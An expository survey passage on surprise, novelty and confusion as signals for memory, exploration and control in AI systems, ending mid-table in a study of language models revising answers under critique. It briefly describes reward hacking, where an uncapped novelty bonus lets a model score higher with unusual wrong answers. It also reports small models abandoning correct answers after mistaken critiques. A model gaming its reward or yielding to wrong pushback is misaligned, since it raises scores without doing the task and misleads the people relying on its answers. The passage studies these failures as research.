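Surprise can also determine what an agent stores. Most language models use the transformer architecture, which compares each new token (a word or part of a word) with all the earlier ones in a limited window. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the window's length. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) adds a small neural network that serves as long-term memory. Its weights keep changing while the model reads, and surprise controls how much they change.

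Titans converts each token into a key and a value, and the memory network learns to return the value when given the key. If *M* is the memory network and *k* and *v* are the key and value, the error is ℓ = ‖*M*(*k*) − *v*‖². The memory then changes in two steps:

*S*ₜ = ηₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ

*M*ₜ = (1 − αₜ)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

Here *S* is the update to the memory's weights, not the Bayes factor. The gradient ∇ℓ measures how the error would change with each weight. Its size is the momentary surprise, which is large when the memory returns the wrong value. The term ηₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ carries over surprise from earlier tokens, and αₜ sets how much the memory forgets. The model computes η, θ and α for every token.

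The carried-over term is included because important information often follows a surprising moment without being surprising itself. Suppose the memory is a single weight with a value of 0, and the correct value and the key are both 1. The gradient is −2, so with θ = 0.1 and no forgetting, the weight rises by 0.2. If the next token produces no error, the gradient is zero, but with η = 0.5 the weight still rises by 0.1. The model can set η near 0 when the subject changes and near 1 when the new token is closely related to the ones before it.

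This surprise signal measures prediction error, so a sequence of random characters would also score highly. The learned settings therefore have to keep noise from filling the memory. Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans outperformed recent recurrent models and transformers with the same context window, and handled contexts of more than 2 million tokens. Their models had up to 760 million parameters, which is small for a language model.

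Because no official code was available, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, wrote their own version and tested it on three tasks. The memory helped in each task where they compared versions with and without it, but Titans did not always beat established models:

- In predicting hidden words in news articles, Titans had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.043, compared with 0.042 for a standard model and 0.040 for Titans without its memory.
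- In recommending films, the memory raised the mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the right film is nearer the top of the list, from 0.34 to 0.44. An established recommender scored slightly higher, at 0.45.
- In forecasting transformer temperatures in a power network, the memory on its own had a mean squared error of 0.487, compared with 0.493 for the better of two rival models.

Di Nepi and colleagues attribute the shortfalls mainly to the way Titans splits its input into chunks. They also froze the rest of the model and let only the memory's weights change on new text. Over 50 passes through the data, accuracy and F1 changed only in the fourth decimal place, and then slowly got worse. One possible explanation is that the frozen part kept producing the same keys and values while the memory changed. The experiments support adding such a memory, but they removed the memory as a whole,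 so they do not show how much of the benefit came from using surprise to control the updates.

Some of the same researchers later argued in *ATLAS* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025) that the token-by-token approach memorises individual tokens and can miss the context that gives them meaning. Their memory minimises its error over a window of recent tokens instead of only the latest one. They report better results than Titans on very long texts, but they also changed the memory's capacity and update method.

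### Choosing which experiences to store

A simpler design stores an experience only if its surprise exceeds a threshold. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) uses this design in an image classifier. A fixed, pretrained network converts each image into a list of numbers. A small predictor reconstructs the full list from a partial view, and its error is the surprise. The system stores surprising examples and replays them in periodic "sleep phases" to train a simple classifier.

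Mouchon presented 1,000 classes of image in 50 batches and then tested the system on the oldest five. Without replay, it classified 65.8% of the images correctly. Replaying everything it had seen raised the figure to 83.7%. Storing only the surprising examples halved the storage and gave 84.2%. Each condition ran only once, so Mouchon considers the 0.5-point difference to be within the variation between runs.

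It is also unclear whether surprise was responsible for the saving. Storing even three examples per class gave 78.8%, so many of the stored images were evidently redundant. A random half of the examples might have done as well as the surprising half, but Mouchon does not report comparing the two. The choice of what to replay mattered far more. When the system replayed only the last five batches, retention of the oldest classes fell to 41.2%, well below the result with no replay.

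A second system uses a related score to decide how a vision-language model should respond. The score is low when a query closely matches something in the system's memory and high when nothing matches, so it measures novelty more than surprise. The system instructs the model to answer firmly when the score is below 0.35, to hedge when it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and to say that the concept is new and ask for an explanation when it is above 0.65.

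This external detector separated known from novel concepts with an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.618 for the model's verbal confidence. The test was small, with eight draws of 15 known and 15 novel concepts. A concept counted as known if someone had taught it to the system, and the detector checks the store of taught concepts directly. The result shows that a separate detector can reliably identify what is in a memory, but not that it would predict whether the model's answers are correct better than verbal confidence does.

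In *Worth Remembering*, Gorlo, Wise and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that Mouchon's study lacks. Their robot had to answer questions about what it saw on long journeys, such as the colour of the hat on a person who opened a door. It already kept a map of objects and places, and the researchers added short video clips of surprising moments.

In Gorlo and colleagues' robot, a pretrained video network summarises the last 64 frames as 1,024 numbers. The robot compares each number with its recent average and divides the difference by its recent standard deviation. Surprise is the mean size of these scaled differences. When it peaks above a threshold, the robot stores eight frames. The video network helps because it tends to ignore unpredictable detail. If the robot used raw pixels instead, leaves moving in the wind would always seem surprising, a problem that also affects agents rewarded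 for surprise. Gorlo and colleagues call their measure Bayesian surprise, but show that with such a simple predictive model it is nearly equivalent to Shannon surprise.

They compared four versions of the robot's memory on seven recordings, and gave each version that stored episodes the same amount of space.

| Episodes stored | Questions answered correctly | Average error in location | Average error in time |
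|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 41.8 m | 1.79 min |
| At regular intervals | 76.1% | 40.3 m | 1.94 min |
| At random moments | 76.1% | 41.3 m | 1.97 min |
| At surprising moments | 79.6% | 36.6 m | 1.51 min |

More than half of the gain in correct answers came from storing any episodes, and choosing surprising ones added 3.5 percentage points. Surprising episodes also improved the robot's estimates of when things happened, whereas regular and random episodes made those estimates worse than having no episodes, perhaps because redundant images confused the language model that answered the questions. The robot stored only 1.7% of all frames, but using the episodes increased the language model's token use by 13%. The results are averages of three runs.

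Surprise probably helps here because people tend to ask about notable events, and it would be less suitable for questions about routine ones. A separate test on dividing videos into events shows a similar limit. On varied everyday videos, the method had an average F1 score of 0.833, compared with 0.817 for the best supervised method. On Olympic sports videos it scored 0.423, below several supervised methods, because the boundaries there depend on knowing the sport. The change from a run-up to a jump is meaningful to a viewer who knows the triple jump, but it may not be surprising. The robot also doesn't get used to things, so something unusual that keeps returning will trigger storage each time.

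### Surprise without learning

Wang and colleagues argue that the standard measures of surprise are poor guides to whether an agent is learning. Shannon surprise can be high even when there is nothing to learn, as when a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. Bayesian surprise avoids this problem, but each new observation changes the agent's belief less as evidence accumulates, so an experienced agent may barely register a rare and important anomaly.

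Their alternative looks at a series of observations. Mutual information measures how much knowing a system's input reduces uncertainty about its output:

I(*x*; *y*) = H(*y*) − H(*y* | *x*)

where H is entropy. Mutual information surprise is the change in the estimate of this quantity after *m* new observations are added to the *n* old ones. If the true mutual information has not changed, the estimate should, with probability at least 1 − ρ, change by an amount in this range:

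ln((*n* + *m*)/*n*) ± √(2*m* ln(2/ρ)) × ln(*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m*)

With 100 old observations, 20 new ones and ρ = 0.1, the range is about −0.25 to 0.62 nats. A result above the range suggests that the agent has begun to understand the system better, and a result below it suggests that learning has stalled or reversed.

Wang and colleagues tested the measures on a system that outputs the last digit of its input. In most of the six scenarios, the agent began with 100 correct examples with inputs between 0 and 30, then received new data.

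| New data | Mutual information surprise | Shannon and Bayesian surprise for single observations |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs from 30 to 100, same rule | Within the range | Frequent spikes, though the rule is unchanged |
| The same example 100 times | Below the range | Decline, but with no threshold to mark stagnation |
| Inputs from 30 to 100, random outputs | Below the range | Erratic |
| Inputs up to 500, always far from earlier ones | Above the range | Erratic |
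| Correct outputs, after 100 initial examples with random outputs | Above the range | No consistent response |
| A different rule with new outputs for inputs above 30 | Above the range | No consistent response |

The weakness is clearest in the third scenario, where the agent is collecting noise and its understanding is getting worse, but neither standard measure consistently reflects this. Adding up surprise over time did not solve the problem. When the agent saw the same example repeatedly, cumulative Bayesian surprise rose, while the total over the last 20 steps fell.

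The test has features that favour the new measure. Wang and colleagues defined the correct response in each scenario in terms of mutual information. They also computed the standard measures from a smooth statistical model, which fits poorly when the output climbs to 9 and then drops to 0, so some of the erratic behaviour may come from the model. Mutual information surprise is also ambiguous, because it exceeds the range both when an agent discovers a new rule and when it merely samples far from everything it has seen. It needs at least two new observations, so an agent cannot use it to decide how to respond to a single event.

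The researchers' control policy resolves some of the ambiguity by checking which entropy has changed most. If the variety of inputs has changed, the agent explores more or less widely. If the relation between input and output has changed, the agent splits its data into old and new, continues with both, and drops whichever triggers the alarm again first.

They tried this policy in a simulation where ten mobile sensors map pollution that spreads, decays and comes from a growing number of sources. One existing method takes extra samples near any reading with high Shannon surprise. Adding the policy lowered its average squared error from 6.64 to 1.60. With Bayesian surprise as the trigger, the error fell from 2.79 to 0.87. Taking 2.5 times as many samples without the policy lowered the errors only to 6.23 and 2.72.

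A cruder rule discarded all earlier data whenever cumulative Shannon surprise passed a threshold. Pollution levels were always changing, so the rule triggered constantly and left too few observations to draw a map. The Shannon surprise method's error tripled, from 6.64 to 19.98.

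## Surprise and novelty as guides to exploration

An agent that learns by reinforcement tries actions and repeats the ones that earn reward. This works badly when rewards are rare. In a maze that pays only at the exit, an agent moving at random may never get there, and until it does, it has no reason to prefer one corridor to another. An intrinsic reward supplies a reason. The agent rewards itself for surprise or novelty and learns from the sum

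*r* = *r*ᵉ + β*r*ⁱ

where *r*ᵉ is the environment's reward, *r*ⁱ is the intrinsic reward and β sets its weight. The agent then seeks out whatever scores highly on the intrinsic measure, even if it is useless for the task, so the choice of measure matters a great deal.

### From counting to learning progress

The simplest measure is a count of visits. If *N*(*s*) is the number of times the agent has been in state *s*, a common bonus is

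*r*ⁱ = 1/√*N*(*s*)

Count-based exploration gives an agent a bonus for visiting a state, and the bonus shrinks with each visit. For example, the first visit might earn 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. This works well on a board with a few hundred squares, but an agent with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so nearly every state would count as new. Pseudo-counts address this by using a statistical model to estimate how often the agent has seen similar states, though *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that these estimates can vary widely.

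Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that an agent should learn a model of its environment and reward itself for the model's mistakes. If *s*′ is the next state and *ŝ*′ is the prediction, the reward is

*r*ⁱ = ‖*s*′ − *ŝ*′‖²

Errors should be large in places the agent has not explored. But a model that predicts every pixel also makes errors about drifting clouds. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak and colleagues therefore measured the error on learned features, φ. One network looks at the features of two successive states and guesses which action the agent took between them. This trains the features to keep what the agent can affect and drop the rest. A second network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its error is the reward:

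*r*ⁱ = ‖φ(*s*′) − φ̂(*s*′)‖²

Random network distillation removes the need to predict the future. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda and colleagues pass each state through a target network, *f*, whose random weights never change. A predictor network, *f̂*, learns to reproduce the target's output on the states that the agent visits:

*r*ⁱ = ‖*f̂*(*s*) − *f*(*s*)‖²

The predictor's error in matching the random target network should be high for states unlike those it has trained on, so the error measures novelty. If the predictor learned to copy the target on every input, this signal would disappear. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the fading signal as a serious drawback, along with the method's dependence on how the random network is initialised. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by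 drawing the target's output from a normal distribution.

Ensemble disagreement uses several models of the environment, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, and rewards the variance of their predictions after action *a*:

*r*ⁱ = Varᵢ[*f*ᵢ(*s*, *a*)]

The models' predictions differ where the models have little data. Given enough examples of pure noise, the predictions all converge to the same average and the reward disappears, so disagreement approximates epistemic uncertainty. This requires training several models instead of one.

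The last measure, learning progress, rewards the fall in error:

*r*ⁱ = previous error − current error

Schmidhuber suggested this in 1991 too, as a remedy for a fault in rewarding error itself.

### The noisy television

Suppose an agent finds a television showing random static and a lever whose effect it can learn. It cannot predict either at first. Its prediction error for the static stays at 1.0 however long it watches, while its error for the lever halves with each pull.

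| Visit | Error: television | Error: lever | Progress: television | Progress: lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

An agent rewarded for error has no preference on the first visit. After that, the television always gives it more reward, so it watches static indefinitely and never explores the maze. An agent rewarded for progress gets no reward from the television, and it pulls the lever until something else offers faster progress. It cannot measure progress on a first visit, so it also needs something else to make it try each option, such as occasional random actions.

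A count-based agent would divide its time equally if it treated the television as one state. If it treated each screen of static as a new state, it would collect the full bonus every time.

The learned features of Pathak and colleagues leave out a television that the agent cannot influence. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) showed that these features fail when the agent has a remote control. The agent's actions then change the screen, so the features have to represent it, but the picture is still unpredictable.

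Another remedy is to predict the noise and subtract it. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, trained a network to output both a prediction and the variance σ̂² that it expects around that prediction. The reward, averaged over the parts of the observation, is

*r*ⁱ = (*s*′ − *ŝ*′)² − ησ̂²

With η = 1, the television stops giving reward once the network has learned to expect an error of 1.0. In grid worlds of four and six rooms with no television, this agent explored about as well as one rewarded for plain error. When the agents could trigger a television with an action, only the one that subtracted noise explored much. It is still vulnerable early on, because static gives reward until the variance estimate becomes accurate.

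Other rewards create similar traps. Belikov (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent rewarded for control over its surroundings may keep flipping a switch with many settings. Belikov doubts that any change to the agent can solve this, and suggests limiting its energy so that it must eventually leave to recharge.

### Measuring progress directly

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, built learning progress into a method called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation. An error model learns how large an error the previous version of the dynamics model would be expected to make in the same situation. The reward is

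*r*ⁱ = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

For static, the two terms are equal on average, so the reward averages zero. For the lever, the logarithm makes the reward 0.69 each time the error halves, until the error stops falling.

A simpler method keeps a copy of the old model and uses the difference between the two models' errors as the reward. Hou and colleagues proved that this reward can be negative even when the agent has learned something, and that using the expected error prevents this. Their proof assumes normally distributed noise with constant variance.

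The first test of the LPM reward used pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The LPM reward fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. The noise-subtracting method's reward took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then it was higher for one kind of pair than the other.

In a three-room maze with 2,176 possible states, LPM agents visited an average of 1,348 states across three conditions, 7.6% more than the next best method. The conditions were a maze without noise, one with a wall of flickering pixels, and one where standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Without noise, a method that rewards agents for reaching states far from those already visited did slightly better than LPM.

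A driving task shows the trade-off more clearly. The agent moves a car in a valley, and in the noisy version an extra action freezes the car and returns random readings. Each agent's score is the share of 100 regions it visited.

| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
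| Prediction error minus expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Plain prediction error on learned features beat LPM by 14 points without noise but came last with noise. In the noisy version, LPM led the ensemble by only 6 points, and its results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points over five runs, so the two may be equally good there. LPM needs less computation because it uses two networks rather than a whole ensemble.

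Hou and colleagues also tried LPM on video games, where it had the best score in four of six comparisons. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very rare rewards that was long a standard test of exploration, LPM earned a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took 50 million.

### Choosing which goals to practise

Learning progress can also guide an agent's choice of what to practise. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot on a play mat. One module predicted the results of the robot's movements, and a second, metacognitive module tracked how fast those predictions were improving. The robot favoured activities with rapid improvement and moved by itself from simple ones to more complex ones. People seem to choose tasks in a similar way. In a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, the models that best explained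 people's choices included learning progress.

The difficulty is estimating progress when there are thousands of possible goals. An agent can stop and test itself on all of them, which is slow, or update its estimate for a goal only when it practises that goal, which misses any improvement carried over from similar ones. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a language model to read a goal and estimate the agent's current chance of achieving it. Similar goals have similar internal representations in the model, so practice on one goal updates the estimates for its neighbours. The system keeps earlier versions of the estimator and calculates

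progress = |estimated success now − estimated success earlier|

The agent then picks goals in proportion to their progress, measured as the absolute change in success rate, with some random choices. Suppose success has stayed at 0% on one goal and 95% on another, risen from 30% to 50% on a third, and fallen from 80% to 60% on a fourth. The first two goals score zero, and the other two score 0.2 each. Using the absolute value makes the agent practise skills it is losing as well as those it is gaining.

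Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN, which estimates an agent's learning progress, in Little-Zoo, a text-based world whose goals belong to hidden families. The agent mastered every goal with MAGELLAN, whereas earlier ways of estimating progress failed unless experts had first grouped the goals. Freezing the language model so that it stopped learning gave poor results. MAGELLAN is thus a full control loop that monitors learning by estimating progress and controls it by choosing goals.

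### Why language models stop exploring

Language models face a different exploration problem when they learn from verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks them, and training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

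If two of eight answers are correct and receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Training strengthens an approach that works, so the model samples it more often and tries fewer alternatives, which leaves training fewer alternatives to strengthen. As this repeats, the entropy of the model's choice of next token falls. Researchers call a severe fall "entropy collapse". *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports one in a search agent, whose entropy dropped from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps.

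Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, showed that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. They also found that collapse makes a model's certainty less useful as a signal. Before training, their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model generally gave higher probabilities to correct answers than to wrong ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them.

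One remedy for entropy collapse is to raise a limit on each update. Training methods of this kind discourage updates that change a token's probability by more than a set ratio. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token at 80% can rise to 96% in one update, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 gives rare but successful tokens more room to rise, and it prevented collapse in the experiments by Jin and colleagues. Another remedy rewards entropy only when it falls below a set level. When that level was the model's entropy before training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept rising and ended above that of the model whose entropy collapsed.

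Entropy can also be too high. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite failure, entropy explosion, in which random choices overwhelm the learning signal. It reports that the higher update limit prevents collapse but that performance still stalls later. Jin and colleagues found that entropy was a poor guide to performance on most tests, and that higher entropy went with much lower scores on a coding test.

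### Rewarding unusual answers

An entropy reward depends on the model's whole distribution over next tokens, so it is the same whichever token the model picks and cannot favour a new solution over a familiar one. Four recent methods reward particular answers instead.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried visit counts. They converted each answer into a numerical summary and counted how often answers fell into the same cell of a grid, but most landed in the same or neighbouring cells. They turned to perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model found its own text. Their bonus, *B*, is the average Shannon surprise per token, and they add it to the reward for correctness, *r*, with a cap:

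total reward = *r* + ω × min(|*r*|/κ, α*B*)

Here α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap and ω falls during training. Suppose that a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω = α = 1 and κ = 4. With the bonus, a familiar correct answer with *B* = 0.1 receives 1.1 and a very unusual one 1.25. A confident wrong answer receives −0.9 and an unusual one −0.75, so confident errors are punished most. The method also kept the perplexity of correct answers lower than that of wrong ones throughout training, while the difference vanished under ordinary GRPO.

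Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measured novelty with the model's hidden states. They average these over an answer to get a vector *h*, and compare it with the vectors of all the answers in the group:

bonus = *h*ᵀΣ⁻¹*h*, where Σ = λ*I* + Σⱼ *h*ⱼ*h*ⱼᵀ

The matrix Σ records which directions the group has covered, *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps Σ invertible. With λ = 1 and three answers, two with the vector (1, 0) and one with (0, 1), the two similar answers get a bonus of 1/3 each and the third gets 1/2. The bonus cannot exceed 1.

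*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives a novelty bonus only to correct answers. The bonus is 1 minus the answer's similarity to the most similar earlier answer to the same question. *ExTra* adds it after GRPO has calculated the advantages. Less familiar solutions therefore score higher even on a question that the model always gets right, so the model can still learn from that question.

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, also reward only correct answers, but judge novelty with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. If the model being trained were the judge, its idea of what is unusual would shift as it learned. Answers ran to about 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable, so the score, *s*, averages only the 100 that the frozen copy found most surprising. With μ and *σ* as the mean and standard deviation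 of *s* among correct answers to the same question, a correct answer earns

bonus = 0.1 × (*s* − μ)/*σ*, with the fraction limited to between −2 and 2

All four methods outperformed training without the bonus. In the table, pass@*k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

| Bonus | Model and test | Baseline | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped perplexity | Qwen3-4B-Base, four mathematics tests | GRPO: 48.2% average accuracy | 50.6% |
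| Hidden-state novelty | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | GRPO: pass rate with 256 attempts | Same rate with 80 attempts |
| Novelty of correct answers, plus restarts | Qwen3-1.7B, six mathematics tests | GRPO: 47.1% pass@1, 66.4% pass@16 | 52.0% pass@1, 73.2% pass@16 |
| Surprise to a frozen copy | OLMo3-7B, OlymMATH-Hard | GSPO, a related method: 29.0% pass@32 | 36.0% pass@32 |

The "restarts" are a second technique in ExTra. The novelty bonus alone accounts for most of the gain, at 51.1% pass@1 and 70.6% pass@16.

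The benefit often shows up only over many attempts. Tuyls and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO raised the pass rate for small numbers of attempts but lowered it below the untrained model's for large numbers, and that their bonus prevented this loss. The model of Maniparambil and colleagues gained 7 points in pass@32, but its pass@1 rose only from 2.8% to 3.2%. The test had just 100 problems, so the 7-point gain means it solved seven more. Such a bonus is most useful to someone who can generate many answers and check them.

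Maniparambil and colleagues looked for the cause in the reasoning of their model, which they had trained only on logic puzzles. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model proposed tentative ideas 70% less often on hard mathematics problems and abandoned lines of reasoning 80% less often. With the bonus, it backtracked as often as before training and proposed tentative ideas at about 60% of the earlier rate. But accuracy on one type of puzzle fell from 79.5% without the bonus to 46.0% with it, although two of the other three types improved.

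### Why designers limit the bonus

Without a cap, a model can earn more for an unusual wrong answer than for a familiar correct one. In the perplexity example, a wrong answer with *B* = 3 would earn −1 + 3 = 2, while the familiar correct answer would earn 1.1. Training would then favour improbable wrong answers, which is a form of reward hacking, where a system raises its score without doing the task. With the cap, a wrong answer cannot earn a positive reward as long as ω is smaller than κ.

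Restricting the bonus to correct answers avoids rewarding strange failures, but a large bonus can still reduce accuracy. When Hu and colleagues multiplied their bonus by 5, average pass@1 fell to 41.6%, compared with 48.0% when they removed the bonus and kept the restarts. Timing also matters. Dai and colleagues found that keeping a perplexity bonus at full strength throughout training left average accuracy at 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early on and then cut it abruptly.

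The measure of novelty also has to reflect differences in reasoning, because a paraphrase contains new word sequences but no new idea. When Hu and colleagues compared three measures within their method, similarity of meaning gave a pass@16 of 73.2%, against 68.2% for counting new four-word sequences and 67.9% for the model's own surprise.

Tuyls and colleagues limited the size of their bonus but did not require a correct answer, so the bonus depends heavily on the quality of the model's representations. They also used the measure without training, to pick a varied set of answers to check. It helped strong models find a correct answer in fewer checks, but it did nothing for some weak models and made others worse. It also failed when they sampled at a high temperature, which makes word choice more random. It probably failed there because incoherent text looks novel.

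A bonus for correct answers gives no guidance on a question that the model always gets wrong. ExTra addresses this with restarts. When every answer in a group is wrong, it picks the partial solution with the lowest average entropy and has the model continue from there, on the theory that sound reasoning produces less uncertainty than flawed reasoning. In a test on 600 partial solutions, lower entropy was only weakly associated with a higher chance of success (a correlation of −0.23). Without the novelty bonus, restarts raised pass@1 by 0.9 points but lowered pass@16 by 1.2 points, because the model kept returning to similar starting points.

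## Detecting confusion and responding to it

Researchers disagree about what confusion is and have no standard formula for it. Some theorists class it as a basic emotion, others call it a cognitive state, and others think it comes from judging that something is both new and hard to understand (*The Confrustion Constellation*, 2025).

In practice, confusion detectors measure one of three narrower things: conflict between candidate responses, when an agent favors two incompatible actions at once; contradiction between sources or beliefs that cannot all be true; or lack of progress, when repeated attempts bring the agent no closer to a solution. These can occur separately. For example, an agent that keeps running the same failed search may be considering only one action and have no contradictory evidence.

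### Conflict between possible responses

The best-known measure of conflict comes from neuroscience. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) proposed that the brain detects when a task needs more control by monitoring conflict, which they defined as the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations. A standard example is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. They are slower when "red" is printed in green, because reading is more automatic than naming colours and suggests the wrong answer.

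The researchers measured conflict with Hopfield energy, a quantity from the theory of neural networks. For two responses that inhibit each other, it amounts to the following, apart from a constant factor:

conflict = *w* × *a*₁ × *a*₂

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the activations of the two responses, and *w* is the strength of the inhibition between them. With more than two responses, conflict is the sum of the products for all pairs. If *w* is 1, activations of 0.9 and 0.1 give a conflict of 0.09, two activations of 0.9 give 0.81, and two activations of 0.1 give 0.01. Conflict is therefore much higher when an agent has two strong candidates than when it has no good candidate. Entropy is the same in both cases, because either pair of equal activations converts to probabilities of 50–50.

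Botvinick and colleagues added a unit that computes this quantity to an existing model of the Stroop task. Conflict was highest when word and ink disagreed, and it rose further when the researchers weakened the model's focus on colour. Brain scans showed a similar pattern in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. It responded more strongly to mismatched words when they were rare, which is when people focus less tightly on the ink. In a second set of simulations, the researchers used conflict to adjust the strength of the model's control.

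Researchers still dispute whether the anterior cingulate cortex computes conflict. *Computational Models of Anterior Cingulate Cortex* notes that damage to the region does not consistently impair the adjustments that should follow conflict. Timing is another difficulty. Scalp electrodes record a characteristic wave just after an error and a smaller one after a correct response, but *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* points out that in the model's simulations, conflict on correct trials peaks before the response. *A perspective on neural and cognitive mechanisms of error commission* lists two influential rival accounts, which attribute the brain signal to reinforcement learning or to predictions about the outcomes of responses. Whichever account of the brain is right, the product of activations can be a useful control signal in a machine.

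### When confusion helps people learn

*Confusion* (D'Mello and Graesser, 2014) describes experiments that deliberately confused learners. Each learner discussed flawed research studies with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. On some trials the characters contradicted each other, or both gave wrong opinions, and the learner had to decide what was right. The software later corrected all the false statements. Learners who were confused by the contradictions learned substantially more than on trials without contradictions, and could find flaws in quite different studies. Contradictions that didn't confuse the learner made no difference to learning.

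The researchers controlled who saw a contradiction, but not who was confused by it. Attentive learners may be more likely both to notice a contradiction and to learn from the discussion, so confusion may not explain all of the benefit. D'Mello and Graesser attribute the benefit to the thinking that confusion prompts. In another of their experiments, people tried to work out why devices such as doorbells had broken down. Those whose confusion rose and then partly subsided understood the devices better than those whose confusion kept rising.

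Evidence from educational software is much more mixed. Karumbaiah, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *How does Students' Affect in Virtual Learning Relate to Their Outcomes?*, reviewed 20 studies of confusion and learning. Five found a positive relationship, two a negative one and seven none, while six had mixed results. Outcomes were worse in classrooms than in laboratories. Differences in how long confusion lasts may help to explain the disagreement. In one of the studies, confusion was associated with better learning when at least 40 seconds without confusion followed it, and with worse learning when it lasted at least a minute.

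D'Mello and Graesser sketch a model with similar thresholds, in which a discrepancy must be large enough to notice but not bewildering, and confusion that lasts too long turns into frustration and then boredom. They had not estimated the thresholds, which probably depend on the person and the task. A designer would face the same problem when deciding how long to let a confused agent keep trying.

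Many learners cannot resolve confusion alone. In *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning*, Lehman (2014) asked 105 students to rate what would help. They rated more information highest, at an average of 5.15 out of 6, and taking a break and switching to a related task lowest. In two later experiments, students learned when the intervention gave them a chance to stop and think about the concept.

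### Interrupts and the metacognitive loop

AI researchers considered how a program should respond to trouble long before language models existed. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, argued that a system pursuing one goal at a time needs an interrupt mechanism to suspend the current goal when something more urgent happens. He also described several reasons to stop working on a goal, including discouragement after a set of methods has failed. In Soar, a later AI architecture that Botvinick and colleagues cite as a precursor, an impasse such as a conflict between two selected rules triggers problem-solving.

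Anderson and Perlis (2005), in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, proposed a more general design called the metacognitive loop. It has three steps:

1. Note an anomaly, such as a contradiction between beliefs or a failed expectation.
2. Assess what kind of problem it is and how serious.
3. Guide a response, which may be to ignore the anomaly, relearn something or ask for help.

*The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) tested the loop on reinforcement learners that moved around a small grid and learned where to find rewards. The researchers then changed the rewards. A standard learner was slow to correct its old habits. The loop compared the rewards with those the learner expected. When they differed enough, it could make the learner explore more for a while or discard what it had learned and start again. Learners coped better with the changes when they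 had the loop. The assessment step matters because starting again is wasteful after a small change, when most of the old knowledge still holds.

In these simple worlds, a designer could list the expectations in advance. A language model works with open-ended text, so contradictions are harder to define and detect.

### Contradictory evidence in language models

When a document or reviewer contradicts a language model, the model should change its answer only if the document or reviewer is right. A test in which the challenge is always wrong cannot measure this, because a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. *Do Language Models Know When to Change Their Mind?* (jbarnes850, 2026) therefore used both valid and invalid critiques. Small open models answered 969 science and commonsense questions. After each answer, the model read a valid critique if the answer was wrong,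 or a mistaken one if it was right.

The last column of the table gives *d*′, which measures how well a model's revisions distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. It is Z(share of wrong answers revised) − Z(share of right answers revised), where Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that revises wrong and right answers at the same rate scores zero.

| Model | Wrong answers revised after a valid critique | Right answers revised after an invalid critique | *d*′ |
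|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 98.6% | 87.3% | 1.06 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 92.4% | 36.1% | 1.79 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 63.7% | 9.9% | 1.64 |

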